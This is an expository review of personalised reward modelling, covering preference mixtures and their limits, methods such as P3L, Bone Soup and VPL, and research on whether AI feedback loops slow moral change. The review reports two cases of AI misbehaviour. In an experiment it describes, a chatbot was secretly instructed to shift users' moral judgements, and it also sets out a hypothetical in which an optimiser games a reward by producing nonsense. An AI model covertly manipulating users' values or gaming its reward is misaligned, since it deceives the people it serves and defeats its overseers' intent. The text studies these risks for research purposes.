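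Grey sheep, the users who resemble no group, can lie inside the convex hull. In the triangle example, two of the prototypes are P at (3, 1) and Q at (1, 3). A person at (2, 2) is an exact blend of the two, yet disagrees with each of them on about 15% of random comparisons. A person at (6, 1) is outside even the cone, so no mixture can describe them, but they disagree with P on only 5%. A search for people who resemble no group would pick out the person at (2, 2) and miss the person at (6, 1). Grey-sheep research is therefore a useful warning about relying on similar users, but we can't use it to estimate how many people lie outside a hull.

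### Who are the badly served users?

None of these studies identifies badly served users by demographic group or by the values they hold. Zhao and colleagues define minorities by how rare their simulated preferences are, and note that rarity isn't necessarily tied to demographics. Cai and colleagues select people by accuracy alone. Eldagla and colleagues report only averages across everyone. Dong and colleagues did find minority users, but these were reward models rather than people.

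Assuming that people with rare preferences belong to religious, ethnic or national minorities would not fill this gap. Someone with very unusual tastes may belong to the largest group, and someone from a small group may want the same chatbot answers as most people. Ali and colleagues found that models tuned on different groups' ratings behaved slightly differently, but that difference does not measure how well a personalised system serves each group.

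PRISM would allow a direct test, because it links each participant's choices to their answers about their background and what they want from a model. A researcher could compare prediction accuracy across groups and across stated values. With only about 19 comparisons per person, results for individuals would be mostly noise, but averages over a few hundred people could reveal a gap of several points.

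## Can a model reach preferences beyond the hull?

A model can reach preferences beyond the hull. The simplest way is to allow negative weights, which extends the model's reach from the convex hull to the span of its components. Preferences outside the span need a new component, a model that adjusts more than its mixing weights, or a description in words. The further a method can reach, the more easily it fits noise in a person's answers as if it were an unusual taste.

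### Negative weights

A weight of −0.5 on a humour component has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on its reverse, a component that subtracts a point wherever the original adds one. A model with K signed components can therefore produce the same rankings as a model with 2K non-negative components in opposed pairs. For this reason, when Eldagla and colleagues simulated opposed tastes, LoRe needed two components to match a signed model with one.

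Simplex weights on opposed pairs still limit how strong a preference can be. If the components are detail at (1, 0), humour at (0, 1) and their reverses at (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the hull is a diamond. A person at (1, −0.5), who likes detail and mildly dislikes humour, lies outside it. But scaling that preference down by a third gives (0.67, −0.33), which lies on the diamond's edge and ranks every response in the same order.

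A model that allows negative weights can mistake a preference for an aversion, which non-negative weights rule out. Suppose a component measures clarity and a person's true weight on it is 0.5. When two responses differ by one unit of clarity, this person picks the clearer one 62% of the time. After five such comparisons, there is a 28% chance they have picked the less clear response more often, and a signed model would give clarity a negative weight. After 25 comparisons, the chance is still about 10%. A penalty on large weights makes the error smaller but doesn't correct its sign.

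The risk is greater when a system optimises the reward rather than only using it to predict choices. A component that rewards detail probably rewards coherence too, because the detailed responses that people preferred also made sense. If the component gets a negative weight for someone who dislikes detail, the reward then penalises coherence as well. Its predictions could still look accurate, since nearly all candidate responses are coherent, but an optimiser could raise the reward by making the language model write nonsense. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this but doesn't remove the incentive to do it.

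Signed components are also harder to interpret, because different sets of components can predict exactly the same choices. A model might describe people by their weights on detail and humour, or by their weights on "detail plus humour" and "detail minus humour". Someone with weights (2, 1) in the first description has weights (1.5, 0.5) in the second, and someone with (1, 2) has (1.5, −0.5). Requiring non-negative weights would rule out the second description because of that −0.5. This requirement doesn't always leave a single description, since the corners can often move outwards and still enclose everyone, but it leaves far fewer. That matters to a developer who wants to inspect a component or fix everyone's weight on it.

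### Keeping both ends of every direction

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses opposed pairs of components to adapt simulated robots and cars to individual users. Its method, P3L, turns each recorded movement into a list of numbers. For every comparison in the training data, it subtracts the rejected movement's list from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. The analysis doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so P3L keeps each direction and its reverse as separate components.

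To fit a new user, P3L takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that each component gives to the user's choices, then rescales these means to sum to one, which gives simplex weights. For example, if there is one direction and it gives every choice a probability of 0.8, its reverse gives 0.2, so the net weight on the direction is 0.6. Because every component has its opposite, the components' cone fills the whole span.

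The components depend little on what people prefer. Reversing a user's choice would only reverse the direction of the difference between the two movements, which has little effect on the directions the analysis finds. In the version that doesn't know who made each choice, the encoder also learns from the movements alone. A property can therefore become a component even if nobody in the training population cares about it, as long as the recorded movements vary in it.

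Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on unfamiliar behaviour by training it without one of the simulated users and then fitting that user's preferences with 30 comparisons. They compared it with VPL, which summarises a user's past choices as a short list of numbers. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on new comparisons, 15 per user for the robot arm and 10 for driving.

| What the held-out user wants | VPL | P3L, knowing who made each choice | P3L, anonymous choices |
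|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: goal 1 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm: goal 2 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm: goal 3 | 0% | 100% | 77% |
| Robot arm: goal 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving: high speed | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Driving: the right-hand lane | 68% | 92% | 90% |
| Driving: no collisions | 60% | 84% | 70% |

These users are outside the training sample but could still be inside the hull or the cone, and the experiment didn't test for either. We can make a reasonable guess for the robot arm. Reaching the left goal conflicts with reaching the right one, so if the four goals lie to the left, right, top and bottom, the users' values are roughly (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). No non-negative mixture of the other three points to the right, so the user who wants the right-hand goal is outside their cone. But that user wants the reverse of what the left-hand user wants, so their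 values are inside the span. P3L used only two directions for this task, which is consistent with this guess. VPL scored zero for goal 3, ranking every test pair the wrong way round in all five runs, which also suggests a reversal.

The driving users' values may be outside even the span of the others', because speed, lane and collisions are different things to care about. P3L could still fit them if the recorded drives varied in all three. Its accuracy was lower here. These figures are rough, because with ten test comparisons each mistake lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

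Accurate predictions didn't always lead to the right behaviour. For the user who wanted goal 4, the anonymous version predicted every choice correctly, but an arm trained on its reward earned 15.1 points, compared with 17.5 for an arm trained on VPL's reward. In a kitchen simulation with four tasks and no held-out users, the anonymous version predicted 72% of choices, but its robot completed the user's preferred task in under 5% of attempts. The version with choices labelled by user predicted only slightly more choices, 78%, but its robot succeeded in 66% of attempts. Each simulated user also wanted only one thing, which made their preferences easier to identify than most real people's.

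### Subtracting one model from another

Developers can also use negative weights on whole models. A task vector is a model's fine-tuned parameters minus its starting parameters. A rewarded soup adds several task vectors to the starting model with simplex weights. A negative weight subtracts a task vector, which should make the behaviour the fine-tuning produced less likely. According to Xie and colleagues, researchers first used this to make models unlearn things.

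Bone Soup produces negative coefficients through a system of linear equations. It trains each of its n models on a blend of the rewards, with a share β for one reward and an equal share b = (1 − β)/(n − 1) for each of the others. If a user wants reward i to have weight μᵢ, and these weights sum to one, the coefficient for model i is

λᵢ = (μᵢ − b) / (β − b)

The coefficient is negative whenever the user gives a reward less weight than every model's training blend did. With two rewards and β = 0.6, a user who cares only about the first reward gets coefficients of 3 and −2. These cancel the second reward, since 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. For the trade-offs between factual, relevant and complete answers, the researchers chose β = 0.6 and tried eleven sets of weights for each pair of rewards. Eight of the eleven need a negative coefficient.

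These coefficients are necessary. When the researchers used the user's weights directly as coefficients instead, the merged models did worse than Bone Soup on all three trade-offs, and worse than plain rewarded soups on one. But the target weights were always simplex weights, so the negative coefficients only recovered the corners of the original hull.

Even extrapolation can go wrong. In the two-parameter example from the earlier discussion of Bone Soup, coefficients of 3 and −2 give a model at (1, 0.06), but the first reward is highest at (1, 1). The merged model scores −0.87 on that reward, while a model trained on it alone would score 0. Large coefficients also magnify random errors from training. If the two models have independent errors of equal size, the merged model's error is 0.7 times that size with an equal blend and 3.6 times with coefficients of 3 and −2.

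A user who is really outside the cone would need more extreme coefficients. For someone who wants 1.5 of the first reward and −0.5 of the second, the coefficients would be 5.5 and −4.5, and the error would be ten times that of an equal blend. In the two-parameter example, this user's reward has no maximum. Once y is above zero, the reward keeps rising with y because the penalty the user wants to reverse grows faster than the one they want to keep.

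Developers can also extrapolate past a fine-tuned model, by continuing in the direction that training took. If θ₀ is the starting model and θ the merged one, the new model is

θ + α(θ − θ₀)

Xie and colleagues used validation data to choose α from values between 0.1 and 0.5, and found that extrapolation improved the trade-off between helpful and harmless answers. Extrapolation strengthens preferences the model already has, much as multiplying output probabilities with a weight above one does. It might help someone whose tastes are unusually strong, but it can't give the model a preference it never learned. The experiments stopped at 0.5, so they don't show how much further a developer could go before quality collapses.

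A system also can't always follow a reward that describes someone correctly. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie and colleagues steered fixed language models with a second model that scored each possible next token. The results stayed within a narrow range of trade-offs, however strong the guidance was. Building a new merged model for each set of weights gave a much wider range. They explain that guidance can only reorder the tokens a model offers, so it doesn't help much if all of them are poor.

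### New components

Adding a component is the most direct way to reach someone outside the span, but the training data must contain something for it to represent. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe each user with several entries from a shared list of learned patterns. They tried lists of 32 to 512 entries. The number of entries in use levelled off in about the same range whatever the list's length, so most of the extra entries in the longest lists went unused. Cai and colleagues likewise found that going from one base reward function to two helped slightly, and that adding more brought no noticeable gain.

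A new component is more likely to help if it comes from people the model fits badly. Suppose several people dislike humour, and a component trained on their choices lands at (1, −1). The person at (1, −0.5) is then halfway between it and the detail component at (1, 0). Everyone else can keep their old weights, with zero on the new component. The *PAFO* simulations suggest that even a small group's pooled data can be enough. But the developer has to find such a group first, and each extra component adds a weight to estimate for every newcomer.

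### Changing more than the weights

If a system updates the whole reward model for each person, no fixed set of components limits it. But a person's few answers can't determine so many parameters. A linear reward with 15 or more free parameters can fit almost any set of 15 comparisons perfectly, even if the person answered at random, so a perfect fit doesn't show how well it will predict the person's next answer.

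Cai and colleagues tried this in a variant of Meta Reward Modeling that adjusts an entire small network for each user, rather than just the weights on two base functions. The variant's accuracy on unseen PRISM users was 63.8%, against 64.9% for the standard version. For the worst-served tenth of users, it was 37.2% against 37.9%, so the extra flexibility didn't visibly help people with unusual values. The network's input was a fixed embedding of each response, so even this variant couldn't respond to a property that the embeddings left out.

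Both versions reduce overfitting with meta-learning, which trains starting weights that adapt well to individual users. For each training user, the program adjusts the starting weights to fit 10% of the user's comparisons and tests the result on the other 90%. It then changes the starting weights so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. Without meta-learning, accuracy on unseen users fell to 63.1%, so the starting weights contribute more than the base functions do.

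A learned starting point doesn't expand the range of preferences the standard version can reach, because a new user still gets a weighted sum of the same two base functions. It may make distant preferences harder to reach in practice. The method is designed to need only one or a few small adjustments, from a starting point that suits the people in the training data. Someone whose preferences are far from all of theirs might need many more adjustments, and more answers to justify them.

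Variational preference learning (VPL) is another way to avoid fixed components. An encoder network turns a person's comparisons into a latent variable, a short list of numbers with an estimate of its uncertainty. A second network takes that list and a response, and outputs a reward. This second network is nonlinear, so a list halfway between two people's lists needn't give a reward halfway between their rewards. VPL's possible rewards therefore form a curved surface rather than a hull or a span. The second network is trained only on lists like those of the training population, so it has to extrapolate for anyone else.

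The reward network can also learn to ignore the list and give everyone the same reward, a failure called posterior collapse. Kalra and colleagues report a breakdown of this kind in two of their simulations, where the encoder began to output invalid numbers and they had to give it fewer comparisons at a time. VPL also needs a fixed number of comparisons from each user, whereas P3L can use any number.

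These differences in reach have had little effect on accuracy with real users. In the *EpiPersona* experiments, VPL, which uses latent variables, predicted about 58% of unseen PRISM users' choices, and LoRe, which uses simplex weights, predicted 52% to 54%. But a single reward for everyone, trained on more data, did better than both, reaching 62% to 64% on what appears to be the same test.

### Preferences in words

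A person can also tell the system what they want. An instruction such as "Never suggest a recipe with pork" isn't a weight on any component, so it can express an absolute rule or a preference that no component tracks. This can work very well if the language model understands the request, as it did on *Personalized RewardBench*. However, a language model wrote that benchmark's answers, so the needs were ones that such models could already recognise.

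Many people can't easily describe their preferences, or may not be aware of them. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, therefore infer a written profile from a person's choices:

1. A language model guesses which response the person preferred in each comparison, and explains why. The program discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. It does this ten times with random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it held back.
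2. The language model writes a profile of the person from those explanations.
3. The program repeats the guessing with the profile in view, and selects the most useful past choices to show alongside it.

A language model then reads the profile and the selected choices and predicts which new response the person will prefer. With Llama-3.3-70B, this raised accuracy from 57% to 62% for users of Arena, the website for comparing chatbots, and from 54% to 57% on PRISM. Most of the benefit came from the past choices. With the profile alone, accuracy was 54% on both datasets, no better than with no information about the person. The method helped smaller models less. On PRISM, the best version reached 52% with a model of 3 billion parameters, 55% with 8 billion and 58% with 70 billion. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people's preferences better.

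The profiles were only partly specific to individual users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini rated profiles written by the 70-billion-parameter model as strong matches for their own user's statement 56% of the time, and for a randomly chosen user's statement about 47% of the time.

Discarding wrong guesses could especially affect someone outside the hull. In the first step, the language model has no information about the person, so its guesses reflect what people in general would be likely to choose. The choices it gets wrong may be the ones that reveal an unusual value. If someone's tastes were the reverse of those the model predicted, few of their choices would be used in the profile. Ryan and colleagues reasonably discard these cases because an explanation that leads to the wrong prediction is probably wrong.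 A developer could instead keep the choices and prompt the model for a new explanation, including the response the person picked in the prompt.

### How guarantees weaken with distance

In 2017, André Barreto, whose later work on reward features appears above, and his colleagues published a theorem about how well a reinforcement learning agent can handle an unfamiliar goal by reusing what it has learned. Suppose an agent has learned the best behaviour for several tasks, and the reward in task j is a weighted sum of shared features with weights wⱼ. For each behaviour, the agent stores successor features, which are the expected total of each feature that the behaviour will collect in future. When a new task arrives with weights w, the agent multiplies these totals by w to calculate what each old behaviour would earn. At every step, it takes the action with the highest value under any of the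 old behaviours.

If the stored totals are exact, the amount the agent loses by not learning the new task from scratch is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × φ_max × (distance from w to the nearest wⱼ)

Here φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The most that any behaviour could lose is given by the same formula with the length of w in place of the distance. Dividing one by the other shows how informative the guarantee is. With two known tasks, one that rewards only detail and one that rewards only humour, it gives:

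| New task's weights | Position | Guaranteed limit on the loss, as a share of the largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | Outside the cone | 45% |
| (1, 1) | Inside the cone | 71% |
| (1, 0, 2) | Outside the span | 89% |

The guarantee weakens steadily with distance from the nearest known task, with no abrupt change at the edge of the cone. The mild outsider at (1, −0.5) has a better guarantee than the person at (1, 1), whose ranking is an exact blend of the two tasks. Actual losses may be much smaller than the guarantee allows, and a model that blends rewards can serve the person at (1, 1) perfectly. Still, the theorem gives a reason to add components near people who are far from all the existing ones, even if those people are already inside the hull.

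A 2018 extension covers rewards that depend on something the features don't record. It adds a term to the bound equal to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the actual reward and the nearest reward the features can express. Learning more tasks with the same features can't reduce this term.

### Detecting someone the model cannot fit

A developer who could identify people outside the hull could use the riskier methods only for them. High residual error, meaning many wrong predictions remain after the system has found the best weights, can be a sign that a person is outside the hull, but it can also come from inconsistent answers. Meta Reward Modeling puts extra weight on hard-to-predict users without separating these two groups. When Cai and colleagues concentrated this weight on the hardest tenth of users in each batch instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell both overall and for the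 worst-served users.

The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number, and a score test can detect it. For each comparison between A and B, the test takes 1 if the person picked A and 0 if they picked B, subtracts the model's predicted probability of A, and multiplies the result by d, the difference between the two responses' features. It then adds up the results for all comparisons. The errors mostly cancel if the person is merely inconsistent, but if the person cares about something the components leave out, the errors add up in that direction.

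The person at (1, 0, 2) cares strongly about a third property that both components ignore. If the developer knows which property to test, about 16 comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of it would be enough to detect this preference, with a 5% risk of error each way. Fifteen answers are too few to search 4,096 coordinates, but a developer could add up the prediction errors for many newcomers and look for directions that several of them share. Such a direction would be a good candidate for a new component.

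This test fails if the embeddings don't record the property, because the errors then look like noise. Asking some questions twice would help, because if a person gives the same answers both times and the model still predicts them badly, inconsistent answers don't explain the errors.

A model's own estimate of its uncertainty is of limited use as a warning that a person's preferences lie outside the hull. Lee and colleagues represent each comparison as a bell curve over possible preferences and multiply the curves to describe the person. They intend the product to be wide for people with varied tastes, but its width depends only on the widths of the individual curves, not on whether they agree. Ten curves with a variance of 1 always combine into one with a variance of 0.1, even if half of them represent preferences opposite to the rest. The encoder can output wider curves for ambiguous comparisons,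 but contradictions between comparisons don't increase the uncertainty. The training objective also pulls each person's representation towards the learned components. The distance to the nearest component might be a better warning, if the system recorded it before softmax discarded it.

Once the system has flagged someone, it can ask them about pairs on which all the components agree, since only those can reveal a preference outside the cone. If the person consistently rejects the shared judgement, the developer can allow negative weights for them alone. If no weights fit, the system can ask the person to describe what it is getting wrong. It can also show them several quite different responses and let them choose, which is better than confidently giving them the wrong one.

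## What happens to values that nobody in the training population holds?

A mixture can express a value that nobody in the training population holds if the value only combines familiar concerns in new proportions. With non-negative weights, it can't express a value that reverses a judgement all its components share. No choice of weights can express a value that depends on something the components don't record. Moral reforms often involve a reversal or a new concern, so a system that serves most newcomers well may serve a reformer badly.

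### Three kinds of novelty

A new balance of familiar concerns is the easiest case. For example, the person at (2, 2) is an exact blend of P and Q but resembles neither. Some new balances are too lopsided to be blends of P and Q. Everyone at P or Q would give up one unit of detail for 3.5 units of humour, but the person at (6, 1) would refuse. That person is therefore outside the cone, even though both concerns are familiar.

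In a reversal, a person rejects something that everyone in the training population accepts. For example, the person at (−1, 2) dislikes detail. Signed weights can describe this person because the components already respond to detail.

The hardest case is a concern that the model has no feature for. A model that learns its features from people's choices will usually have no feature for a concern that nobody in the training population shares.

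### Bentham on animals

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, gave a well-known example of a new moral concern in 1789. In a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he argued that moral concern for animals should depend on whether they can suffer, rather than on whether they can reason or talk. He saw no reason to let people torment them and compared their legal position to that of slaves.

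His case most resembles a missing feature, although it can look like a reversal. Suppose an eighteenth-century reward model for entertainment is trained on people who value amusement at 1 and animal suffering at 0. Bull-baiting, in which dogs attack a tethered bull, provides one unit of each, so all these people prefer it to no entertainment. Someone who values amusement at 1 and suffering at −2 prefers no entertainment. If the model's only feature is amusement and its weights can be negative, it can fit this choice by giving amusement a negative weight. It will then wrongly predict that the person also dislikes concerts.

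The analogy is weak in several ways. Bentham himself noted that Hindu and Muslim traditions had paid some attention to animals' interests, and *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals* describes how ideas about animals were already changing in his day. A training population drawn widely enough would probably have included people who shared his concern. He also extended a familiar principle, that suffering is bad, to creatures his readers had left out. If the model had a feature for suffering of any kind, familiar components might have described his values quite well. His position was also moderate, since he saw good reason to let people eat animals.

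We also remember Bentham's view because many people came to share it. Other people of his time must have had unusual values that hardly anyone would now call progress, and a reward model couldn't have distinguished those values from his.

### How a model could slow moral change

The argument that AI systems slow moral change relies on a feedback loop. A model learns from people's present preferences, people consult it and adopt some of the views in its answers, and their later choices become training data for the next model. Someone who might have developed a new value moves closer to existing ones instead.

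Simplex weights make this loop more restrictive. If a person's values start inside the hull and move part of the way towards a blend of the components, they stay inside the hull. If nothing else influenced people, no value outside the hull could appear. Suppose everyone uses one model that expresses the population's average values, and each person's values move a tenth of the way towards that average before each retraining. After seven rounds, the differences between people are less than half their original size.

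Some evidence suggests that people adopt a chatbot's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations.

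The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation for their result. A greater limitation is that the chatbot was trying to persuade people, which ordinary assistants usually don't do. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which is closer to normal use, found that models given particular moral principles shifted users' moral inclinations towards those principles, but how long the shift lasted depended on the type of inclination. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's priorities shifted towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

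A change of mind after talking to a model isn't necessarily harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, tries to separate distorted values from genuine development. One of its tests requires explicit evidence that the user regrets a change and blames the AI for it. This test avoids treating every change as manipulation, but it would miss the people who matter most to the argument about slowing moral change, because someone who has fully absorbed a model's values would not regret the change.

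### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that the feedback loop between people and language models leads to lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. It starts with a mathematical model in which many people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person collects noisy evidence and consults an AI system, which bases its answer on everyone's current beliefs. People treat the answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the system, so they count their own evidence twice.

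The outcome depends on the number of people, n, how much the AI trusts each person, λ₁, and how much each person trusts the AI, λ₂. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of the old evidence by

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 0.9, the influence of repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the right answer. If it is 1.1, evidence that has made 50 round trips counts more than 100 times as much as it should. It outweighs new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if trust exceeds just 0.1 in each direction, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The threshold is less alarming for a system with millions of users, because people and models may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

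The theorem is about questions with a right answer, so it applies to moral values only by analogy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that where no objective truth exists, a population could instead converge on harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery.

They also simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played a trusted authority, which read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs. On one topic, the opinions averaged near 0.5 at the start and ended around 0.9.

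Simple averaging would have produced agreement near the middle, so the language model's own tendencies must have contributed to the result. The simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and never received new evidence. The simulation therefore shows that this loop can eliminate disagreement, but it provides little evidence about how fast this would happen among real people.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, selected those most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. They then looked for sudden changes in these trends when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On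 their main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three switches.

This is suggestive, but a new version can also change what people find a chatbot useful for. Among the most active 1% of users, tracked individually, variety fell on all six measures after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The data also records what people wrote about rather than what they valued, and a person could mention fewer moral topics without changing their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops and call for randomised experiments.

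### Personal assistants and old values

Giving each person their own AI model could preserve differences between people while still slowing change within each person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this possibility mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each assistant estimates its user's values from a running average of the past and pulls the user towards that estimate. Meanwhile, the values best suited to current conditions keep changing, and the user tries to catch up.

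If conditions change at a constant rate, a user with no social contacts ends up behind by

lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λw)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its estimate of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. The default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, which give a lag of 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence, the lag would be 20. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24.

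Tomašev and colleagues also let public values influence institutions. This slows change in both, an effect they call double stagnation. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from conditions, society changes at half its underlying pace without the assistants and at a third of its underlying pace with them.

These results partly follow from the assumptions. In this model, an assistant can only pull its user's values towards the past, so more influence necessarily means more lag. The model also assumes that one set of values best suits each group's conditions, which a dissenter might reject. Even so, the equations imply that people always catch up eventually after a sudden change. The remaining gap shrinks by almost two-thirds every 46 steps with the default settings, and about every 130 steps if the assistant's influence is five times as strong. That delay is serious,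 but it is not the permanent lock-in that Qiu and colleagues describe.

### Can a model learn how values change?

If training on present preferences slows moral change, a developer could try training on how preferences have changed over time. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this from 38 gigabytes of historical text, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained a small and a large language model on text from that century, to stand in for people of the time. They used 5,104 questions to measure each model's values along 19 dimensions.

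*ProgressGym* sets three tasks for a system: following values as they change from century to century, predicting the values of later centuries, and influencing a simulated population without holding back its moral progress. It compares retraining on each century's preferences with extending past trends. For example, if support for a view rose from 40% in one century to 60% in the next, a straight-line forecast would be 80% for the century after.

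Forecasting had no consistent advantage over simple retraining. On the prediction task, retraining's best score was 31.7 and forecasting's was 31.3. On the task with mutual influence, forecasting scored 39.0 and retraining 38.6, but some forecasting methods damaged the models so badly that the researchers couldn't score them. They describe these results as exploratory and acknowledge that the historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent and that the texts, over 99% of which are in English, lack cultural variety.

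A straight-line forecast is a signed mixture of past values, since it doubles the latest ones and subtracts the previous ones. It can go outside the hull of past values and continue a reversal that has already begun, but it can't produce a concern that appears nowhere in the record. *ProgressGym* also measures progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. This assumes that later values are better, so a lasting moral mistake would count as progress.

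### Where new values could still come from

People learn about right and wrong from their families, work, friends and reading, and many of these influences don't involve AI. This is the simplest reply to the lock-in argument, and both mathematical models depend on it. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, learning from experience eventually lets people catch up. In Qiu and colleagues' model, independent evidence leads everyone to the truth as long as the echo stays below the threshold. The reply is weaker if people increasingly use AI to read, work and talk to each other.

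Models can also describe views they don't favour. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have knowledge of varied values but express only some of them by default. A user can therefore ask for the best case against a common opinion, or state an unusual value. A model's influence can also work against the status quo. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the effects lasted at least two months. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment moved people in both directions. Whether a persuasive model slows moral change therefore depends on what it argues for and whether users think to ask for anything else.

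Retraining can add newcomers to the training population, and a new component can then represent values that the old components missed. But newcomers can't choose a new value if none of the candidate responses express it, and if only one user in 10,000 holds it, the developer has to look for such people deliberately. Retraining is also too late for anyone who has already moved towards the old model's views.

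### Should a system serve every outside value?

One argument for serving outside values is that the present consensus may be wrong. If so, the people who see the error will at first look like outliers. A system that constantly misunderstands them makes it harder for them to develop and explain their views. Nobody knows in advance which dissenters are right, so this argument supports helping many who turn out to be wrong.

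Another argument is that people should be treated equally, and a person outside the hull gets worse answers because of who else happened to supply data. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), the first version of their work on personalisation, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues call this dependence the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They report that five contractors supplied half the data for one well-known system, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for another. The default therefore already favours the values of a small group.

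The main argument against serving every outside value is harm to other people. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, give the example of a user who adapts a model to write misogynistic comments and post them online. They also warn that personalisation could strengthen a user's biases and divide society. They propose three tiers of control, in which no lower tier can override a higher one:

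1. Laws set limits for everyone, for example by banning child abuse material and incitement to genocide.
2. Each company or developer community adds its own rules. One might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions.
3. Users decide everything else, such as the style or reading level of the answers.

This framework specifies who sets the limits on personalisation, but not where those limits should be. Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would permit personalisation that harms nobody else, but they leave a full philosophical answer to future work. Laws and company rules also reflect the consensus that a reformer wants to change. In 1789 the law in many places still treated some people as property, so legality would have been a poor guide to whose values deserved support.

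Much of this conflict goes away if we separate helping someone express a value from helping them act on it. A reformer like Bentham mainly needs a system that understands an unfamiliar argument and helps state it clearly, which rarely harms anyone. Helping someone impose their values on others needs stricter limits, whether those values are common or rare. The separation is imperfect because some speech, such as incitement, is itself harmful.

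### The hull as an accidental filter

A developer might leave the convex hull as it is to keep out dangerous values, and this works in one case. If every component scores a refusal above instructions for making a poison, every non-negative mixture does too.

But the protection depends on who supplied the data. Suppose 10% of raters enjoy insults aimed at an ethnic minority, and one component represents their taste. The system can then accurately describe a new user who shares that taste by putting nearly all of the user's weight on that component. Meanwhile, someone who wants recipes without onions or garlic for religious reasons may be outside the hull because too few raters shared that preference, even though it harms nobody.

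Enlarging the hull doesn't solve this problem, because a component the developer adds for one dissenter becomes available to every user. Adding opposed pairs of components would allow harmless reversals, but it would also remove the protection against the poison instructions. Developers can avoid this by enforcing safety rules separately, for example with a fixed weight on safety.

The bull-baiting example shows why distance from the hull can't replace such rules. Everyone in the training population was at (1, 0), valuing amusement and ignoring animal suffering. A person at (1, −2) wants to prevent the suffering, and a person at (1, 2) enjoys it. Both are the same distance from the hull, so a filter based on distance would treat them alike.
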